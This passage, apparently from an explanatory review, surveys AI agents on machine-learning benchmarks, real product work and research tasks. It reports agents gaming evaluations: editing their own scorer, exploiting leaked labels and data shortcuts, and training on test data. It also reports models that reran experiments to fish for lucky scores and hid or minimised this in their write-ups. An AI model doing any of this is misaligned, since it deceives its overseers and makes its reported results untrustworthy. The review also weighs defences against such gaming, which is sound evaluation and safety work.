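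OpenAI has already abandoned another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, because of memorisation. In that benchmark, models fix reported faults in public software. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, rising scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The effect may be smaller on MLE-bench, where an agent that remembers a strategy must still write a working program and train a good model within the time limit. But the 2024 results may not hold for the agents now at the top of the leaderboard.

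### Tampering with the scorer

An agent that uses a flaw by accident has made an engineering mistake, while one that uses it knowingly recognises that the shortcut defeats the purpose of the task and takes it anyway. Tampering goes further, because the agent changes the code that measures its performance. MLE-bench's official grader runs outside the agent's reach, so in a normal run an agent can tamper only with the validation scores it computes itself.

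*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured tampering by agents that could edit any file, including the scoring program in their own folder. The three tasks were to predict credit risk, classify small images and judge whether a text is positive or negative. Atinafu and Cohen compared the score each agent reported with one from an untouched copy of the scoring program, and logged whether the training program read any test data.

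The agents were prompted to improve the metric, with no suggestion that they cheat. They tried to change the scoring in half of the runs but never tried to read test data during training.

The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. The backbone models were TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5 (7 billion), which are tiny and old by 2026 standards. Any edit that changed how the score was computed or reported counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The rate was exactly 50% with both models, and two agent designs each made half of the runs, so the simplest explanation is that one design edited the scorer every time and the other never did.

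### Shortcuts in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested seven much stronger agents on tasks with shortcuts hidden in the data. Each agent tried to maximise its score on a public test set, and the researchers then scored its program on a hidden set where the shortcut no longer worked. They built three kinds of task, with 100 to 100,000 examples.

In one kind, the examples come in groups, such as repeated readings from the same household. The value to predict is

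y = signal + group offset + noise

A model can learn the signal from the other columns, but the offset is random for each group. The same groups appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can estimate a group's offset from its training examples. That estimate doesn't help on the hidden set, where all the groups are new. In another kind of task, the public test set contains near-copies of training examples. In the last kind, each label is set by a coin flip, so no method can be right more than about half the time on average without cheating.

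Two language models judged whether each final program was "reward hacking", meaning it raised the score without achieving the real goal. They said yes in 57.1% of their judgements. The rate was 82.5% for the grouped data, 72.5% for the near-copies and 16.3% for the coin flips. Among the agents, it ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The judges' definition includes programs that exploit a shortcut through normal optimization, with no intent to deceive, so not all of this is cheating in the ordinary sense. If a Kaggle contest had the same households in its training and test data, a good competitor would use each household's average, and nobody would object. The firmer evidence comes from the half of the runs in which the prompt warned against overlapping groups, duplicates and other leakage, where the rate was still 54.0%.

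The judges also missed some rule-breaking. The instructions let agents use the public test labels only through the scoring program. On the coin-flip tasks, agents often read the labels directly to compare their candidates, but the judges didn't count this if the final program showed no trace of it.

Another language model looked for signs that the agents had recognised the shortcuts. For six of the seven agents, it found them in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had called reward hacking. An agent can recognise a shortcut without knowing that it is wrong. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its own and submitted the program anyway, which makes those runs the clearest examples of agents knowingly using a flaw.

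### Pressure to raise a visible score

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on 34 adapted tasks, most of them from Kaggle, including Spooky Author Identification. Each agent could see the labels of a public evaluation set, while a private set remained hidden. After every round, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one, up to 30 times.

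Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, making 1,326 runs. Chen and colleagues found that 403 of these runs (30%) used the public labels as a shortcut. Their conclusion gives 462, but their results consistently use 403. Agents took the shortcut on every task and with every model except Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4 took it in 97.1% of its runs. A language model classified the runs, and a comparison with human reviewers suggests that it missed more cases than it wrongly flagged.

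OpenAI's models mostly copied the leaked labels into their predictions, while Anthropic's more often trained on them. Copying produces a perfect public score, but the model being built learns nothing from it. In a task on reading old Japanese script, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private one.

Models that performed better on the private sets tended to exploit the labels more often. The rank correlation was strong (0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30), but it is based on 13 models from four families, so it may partly reflect differences between companies' training methods.

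Agents seem to use the shortcut sooner under pressure. On average, they first used it in round 19.7 when the user was polite, round 4.1 when the user was insistent, and round 12.2 when the user was abusive. Each average comes from only 12 runs, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

The standard prompt didn't forbid using the labels, so many of these runs broke no explicit rule. The rates don't apply directly to MLE-bench, which hides the test labels and has no user demanding improvements. An agent there can still train on its own validation labels, but this is more likely to reduce its medal count than raise it.

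### Which defences work

Several of these studies also measured ways to prevent or catch rule-breaking:

| Defence | Source | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring with code the agent can't edit | Atinafu and Cohen | Tampering succeeded in 50% of runs | 0% |
| General warning against leakage and other shortcuts | Prasad and colleagues | 60.2% reward hacking | 54.0% |
| Written check of each experiment's validity | Prasad and colleagues | 35 of 63 runs | 40 of 71 runs |
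| Reminder that the labels are for evaluation | Chen and colleagues | 12 of 12 runs | 9 of 12 runs |
| Explicit ban on using the labels | Chen and colleagues | 12 of 12 runs | 1 of 12 runs |

Keeping the scorer out of reach is the most dependable of these because it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation, but the test data must be hidden too. Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks that tried both to change the scorer and to read the test data. Protecting only one left the other exposed, and only the two protections together stopped every attack. Protecting the scorer made the ordinary agents' runs 25% to 31% longer, though the extra time was only about 2% when an agent changed nothing. AIRA2's hidden evaluation applies the same two protections to the scores that guide a search.

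Instructions are less reliable. The explicit ban looks very effective, but with only 12 runs, the true rate of violations could be anywhere from near zero to about 38%. The effect of the general warning varied by model. It reduced reward hacking by 24 points for GPT-5.4 but made no significant difference for four of the other models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8 points. The ban may have worked better because it names a specific act, while the warning leaves the agent to work out which patterns in the data are shortcuts. Even a specific ban can fail, since some agents in the coin-flip tasks read the off-limits labels.

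Developers can also inspect the finished programs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka traced how each of their 312 flight-delay programs used the evaluation labels and the data it was scoring, then read every suspicious case. Ten programs broke the data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Removing all ten lowered the best AUC from 0.829 to 0.770.

None of the ten had seen the hidden test data. Some had trained on the labelled evaluation file, which gave them extra examples from the same year as the test flights and probably made their models better. A good test score therefore can't show that an agent followed the rules. Checking the programs before choosing one still left plenty of candidates. Picking the best permitted program from three attempts typically raised the AUC by 0.008 over a single attempt, and the chance that all three would break the rules was about one in a thousand.

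## Results outside Kaggle competitions

In a Kaggle contest, the organizer has already chosen the question, prepared the data and set the metric. Researchers have also tested agents on medical scans, published research problems, mathematics, commercial recommendation systems and the invention of training methods. The results have been very uneven.

### Medical imaging contests

*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) stays close to the Kaggle format, with 20 tasks adapted from ten medical imaging competitions on the website Grand Challenge. The tasks include outlining stroke damage in brain scans and finding diseased teeth in X-rays. Each agent had 24 hours per task on Nvidia H100 hardware. It received the training data, the unlabelled test data and a script for scoring its own validation results. In the main experiment, all three agents used GPT-5.

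| Agent | Mean percentile | Tasks above the 0th percentile | Tasks at the 0th percentile | No valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 9.1 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| ML-Master | 4.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| R&D-Agent | 12.2 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

These percentiles are much harsher than MLE-bench's because they compare an agent only with the ten best human entries, or with all of them if there are fewer. The formula is

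P = 100 × (1 − (R − 1) / N)

where N is the number of human entries and R is the agent's average rank across the contest's metrics. An agent that ranks behind all ten has a rank of 11 and a percentile of 0, even if it would have beaten most of the other entrants.

The raw scores show that the agents did do badly, though. Contests that involve outlining a region often use the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions on a scale from 0 to 1. On the stroke task, the human score was 0.79, while AIDE scored 0.04, R&D-Agent 0.02 and ML-Master 0.00. The agents did better at locating a network of arteries in the brain, where R&D-Agent scored 0.70 and the human score was 0.79.

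Much of the difficulty is in handling the data. Many scans are three-dimensional, and the spacing between measured points varies from scan to scan. A program usually has to rescale the scans, train on small blocks and map its predictions back onto the original grid. Microscope slides can contain billions of pixels, too many to process at once. The agents often overlooked nnU-Net, a widely used tool that configures itself for such tasks, and they typically used only 10% to 20% of the GPU's memory. Most tasks also required a folder of prediction files. R&D-Agent reached the 50th percentile on rating the quality of CT scans, the only task that required just a single table.

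Kenia and colleagues also tested whether the agents lacked good ideas. They gave the three agents the winners' written reports for ten medical contests in MLE-bench and compared each run with one done without the report. Of the 30 comparisons, the score improved in nine and got worse in 16. In the other five, it stayed the same or both runs failed. These are single runs, so some of the changes are noise, but a large benefit from knowing the winning method would have shown up. The agents' main weakness was evidently turning a method into a working program.

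Kenia and colleagues conclude that the backbone model matters much less than the agents' structural limits, but their own results partly contradict this. They tried Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with AIDE and ML-Master on four tasks. On the stroke task, switching from GPT-5 to Claude raised ML-Master's Dice score from 0.00 to 0.65, though that was still only the 25th percentile. With AIDE, Claude did no better than GPT-5 at finding diseased teeth. More time had mixed effects on the same four tasks. Between one day and three, R&D-Agent's mean percentile rose from 25 to 33 and ML-Master's from 0 to 15, while AIDE's fell from 17 to 6.

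*ReX-MLE* is therefore good evidence that the agents of 2025 couldn't transfer their Kaggle skills to unfamiliar medical data. It is much weaker evidence about the agents that now lead MLE-bench, because those agents use newer models.

### Published research problems

AIRS-Bench consists of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research and lists the best published result for each. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on it with the same eight GPUs as in their MLE-bench experiments, for about 72 hours per run and three runs per task. AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 tasks. The researchers then checked all the solution code by hand and found problems with five of those 11 results, leaving six.

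Four of AIRA2's six clean results are for predicting properties of molecules, with errors 8% to 29% below the published ones. It also reduced the error in forecasting rideshare data by 10%, and raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.4% on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to.

The five doubtful results vary in seriousness. On a task about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset from the web, matched the test questions to their published answers and scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a record of 0.78. On another language task, it trained on data that turned out to be the test set. For a programming task, it used a model that had probably been trained on the benchmark. On the last two tasks, which involve comparing sentences, it started from models already trained for nearly the same purpose. Many engineers would do that too, but it means most of the performance came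 from someone else's training. AIRA2's hidden evaluation couldn't prevent any of this, because it hid the labels only on the researchers' machines and they were still available online.

The clean results came mostly from familiar competition techniques, such as averaging several models. For the rideshare task, AIRA2 combined eight forecasting models. Papers that introduce a new model often report the score of that model alone, so an ensemble can beat a published record without a better idea. AIRA2's Kaggle skills clearly carried over to these datasets, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't regard its solutions as fundamental breakthroughs.

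### Mathematical optimisation

*MLEvolve* reports results on 15 mathematical optimization problems, such as packing hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The problems come from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. MLEvolve has the best result on 11 of the 15 when compared with published results from AlphaEvolve, its successor and three other systems.

| Problem | Better | MLEvolve | Best rival | Rivals with a result |
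|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums and differences, problem 1 | Higher | 1.190177 | 1.147989 | 3 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality, variant | Lower | 1.458770 | 1.468762 | 1 |
| Hexagons in a hexagon | Lower | 3.928476 | 3.930092 | 3 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5028628749 | 1.5028628983 | 5 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.454851 | 1.453675 | 4 |
| Minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380897 | 0.380868 | 5 |
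| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.905422 | 0.962694 | 5 |

Only the top two rows of the table show a winning margin of more than 0.1%. On a problem about placing points to avoid small triangles, MLEvolve leads AlphaEvolve by 4 in the seventeenth decimal place, which is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. On packing circles into a square, its result matches a rival's to every digit the rival published, so both systems may have found the same arrangement.

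The comparison is also missing many results. MLEvolve leads on 11 problems, but on seven of them the only other results come from AlphaEvolve or its successor. Four problems have results from at least four rivals. MLEvolve leads on one of these, by about two parts in a hundred million, and ranks fifth of six on another, the second autocorrelation inequality.

Although its developers built MLEvolve for machine learning, it roughly matches specialised systems on most of these problems, which is a notable degree of transfer. But the problems suit automated search unusually well, because a formula scores each answer exactly. The score doesn't depend on a lucky validation split or a hidden test set.

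### A search ranker with real users

Commercial systems test agents in a way no benchmark can, because real users respond to the result. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that improved a search system at Meta. The system ranks the suggested queries that appear when a user taps the search bar, before they type anything. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and changed a ranking model that was already in use.

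Engineers chose the objective. It combines two normalized entropies, which are versions of log loss:

L = 0.3 × click loss + 0.7 × downstream loss

The click loss measures how well the model predicts clicks on suggestions, and the downstream loss measures how well it predicts what users do afterwards. An earlier version of the agents optimised only a measure of click prediction. That measure gave too much credit for easy cases, such as users who were heading for a particular page anyway, and improving it didn't reliably help real users. The engineers gave downstream behaviour more weight because it had tracked live results better in past experiments.

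In each round, the agents searched the code and research literature for ideas, picked about seven changes and trained a separate model for each. Alongside these, they trained a "variance probe" to show how much the score varied by chance. The system accepted a change if it beat the probe by at least 0.0005. Over 31 days, it completed 1,097 experiments and accepted 325 changes (29.6%). The best model reduced the loss by about 3.4%, from 0.6611 to 0.6388.

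The 325 acceptances greatly overstate the number of real improvements. The threshold equals the average difference between past variance probes, so random variation alone will often exceed it. If those differences are normally distributed, about 21% of changes with no effect would pass. If all 325 changes had been separate improvements of at least 0.0005, they would have totaled more than 0.16, seven times the actual gain. Part of the discrepancy arises because some of the accepted changes were alternatives to one another. Li and colleagues advise treating the acceptances as search decisions.

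The live test is much stronger evidence. Over more than a week, users who got the new model searched 0.23% more than those who got the existing one (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.38%). The new model also made suggestions slower to appear, which the agents' objective did not penalize.

The two largest gains came from adjusting training settings, such as how much weight the model gives to downstream behaviour. Several smaller gains came from designs that the agents found in published research and the team had never tried. Engineers also suggested ideas when progress stalled, listed approaches to avoid, reviewed the final model and ran the live test. In the earlier version, they had to step in after the agent's attempts to tune the optimizer failed eight times in a row.

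The work took about 360,000 GPU-hours, as many as 200 passes through the full MLE-bench would take, though on much more powerful GPUs. The experiment shows that the agents could improve a mature system. It doesn't show that they did so more cheaply or effectively than people would have, because Li and colleagues did not give a team of engineers the same month and hardware. It also can't support the paper's claim that the scaffold matters more than the backbone model, because the researchers used only one model.

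*AgentX* (2026) describes a similar system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, that launched 214 model experiments and completed 180. Two of the resulting models increased the time users spent on live streams by 0.865%. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) reports that 886 attempts over ten days produced 262 finished proposals. Of 1,218 archived experiments, 923 gave a valid result.

*AutoLR* (2026) covers two recommendation feeds on a platform called DASHEN. Its agents completed 1,586 evaluations, but only nine launch reviews record how candidates performed with real users. Engineers selected those candidates, and people kept control of live tests and full releases. The nine results therefore reflect engineers and agents working together, and can't show how well a typical candidate would have done.

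### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which the research group Epoch AI uses to test whether an agent can invent a method that other people would want to use. This is different from improving a ranking model one change at a time. The agent has to find a new technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after its initial training on text. Owen and Bye compare the agent's result with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

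Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. It also seems to have relied on existing methods.

Both models also misrepresented their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance. Both acknowledged in their logs that this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and Sol's left them out. A person would therefore have to check every claim, which removes some of the benefit of automating the work.

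Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly reimplementing SDPO, without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Giving a model the paper's text wasn't enough to match the original score either. Similarly, the winners' reports in the medical contests didn't ensure that an agent could carry out the methods they described.

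InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, so a different paper could have produced a higher or lower score. *MLS-Bench* is much broader, with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent must improve one component of a system and show that the improvement holds in other settings and at other scales, because careful tuning may help on only one dataset. Current agents are far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and tuning is easier for them than invention. The two benchmarks' results therefore agree, although the benchmarks use different definitions of a new method.

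### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) appears at first to contradict these findings. It measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, and found that Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks.

TasteVal tests a model's ability to choose experiments separately from its programming. The model decides what to try, and a fixed coding agent runs the experiment and reports back. They repeat this until the model has used 40 hours of H100 computing or 120 hours have passed. The human standard is the best expert attempt on each task. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two per task.

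The result is a compute multiplier, which is 2 for a model that reaches the expert's score with half the experimental computing. Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, so it would need about 17 GPU-hours to reach a score that took an expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably more efficient than the experts, but the size of its lead is very uncertain. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

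The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores show no such acceleration. This can happen because scores usually rise more slowly the longer a task goes on. Suppose an expert scores 0.50 after 20 GPU-hours and 0.55 after 40. A model that scores 0.55 after 20 has a multiplier of 2, because the expert needs twice as many GPU-hours to reach that score, but it is only 0.05 ahead of the expert at 20 GPU-hours.

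### Why the findings are compatible

These tests leave different parts of the work to the agent:

| Test | Supplied in advance | Left to the agent | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLEvolve's mathematics | Problem and exact scoring formula | Search for a better answer | Exact |
| Meta's ranker | Working model, objective and noise threshold | Ideas and code changes | Noisy; typically 3.5 hours per experiment, over a week for the live test |
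| TasteVal | Research problem and coding agent | Choice and interpretation of experiments | Experimental results, within 40 GPU-hours in total |
| ReX-MLE | Scans, labels and scoring script | Whole program, from data preparation to predictions | The agent's own validation scores, within 24 hours |
| InnovationEval | Strong baseline and target metrics | Idea, code and analysis | Noisy training runs, within 3,000 GPU-hours in total |

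The division of labour explains much of the apparent conflict between TasteVal and InnovationEval. An agent can be good at choosing the next experiment and still fail to implement a complicated method correctly. That weakness shows up in InnovationEval's results but not in TasteVal's, because TasteVal gives every model the same programmer. Meta's agents had an easier programming job than those in ReX-MLE because they edited a system that already worked, as agents do in FML-bench. An agent making a small change to the ranker can reuse all the code for loading data, training and scoring, while an agent given a folder of brain scans has to write that code first.

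Quick and reliable feedback also helps an agent accumulate small gains. When MLEvolve works on a mathematical problem, even an improvement in the ninth decimal place of the score is reliable. Meta's agents waited hours for a score that varied by chance, but they could run seven experiments at once, and the engineers had built in a check for noise. In InnovationEval, the agents had to judge for themselves whether an improvement was real, and they used the noise to make their results look better.

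People supplied the metric in every one of these tests, so none of them shows that an agent can decide what is worth measuring. At Meta, that decision determined whether offline gains mattered to users. An agent's ability to make it is also hard to test. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's labels only 77% of the time, so even a model with excellent judgement would probably not score close to 100%.

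The tests also use different human standards. TasteVal uses the best of a few human attempts at a task with limited computing, Meta uses an existing product, and Epoch AI uses SDPO, a published success. Many human research projects produce nothing comparable to SDPO, so an agent that falls short of it isn't necessarily worse than a typical researcher. To test that, Epoch AI would have to give human researchers the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, and count their failures too.
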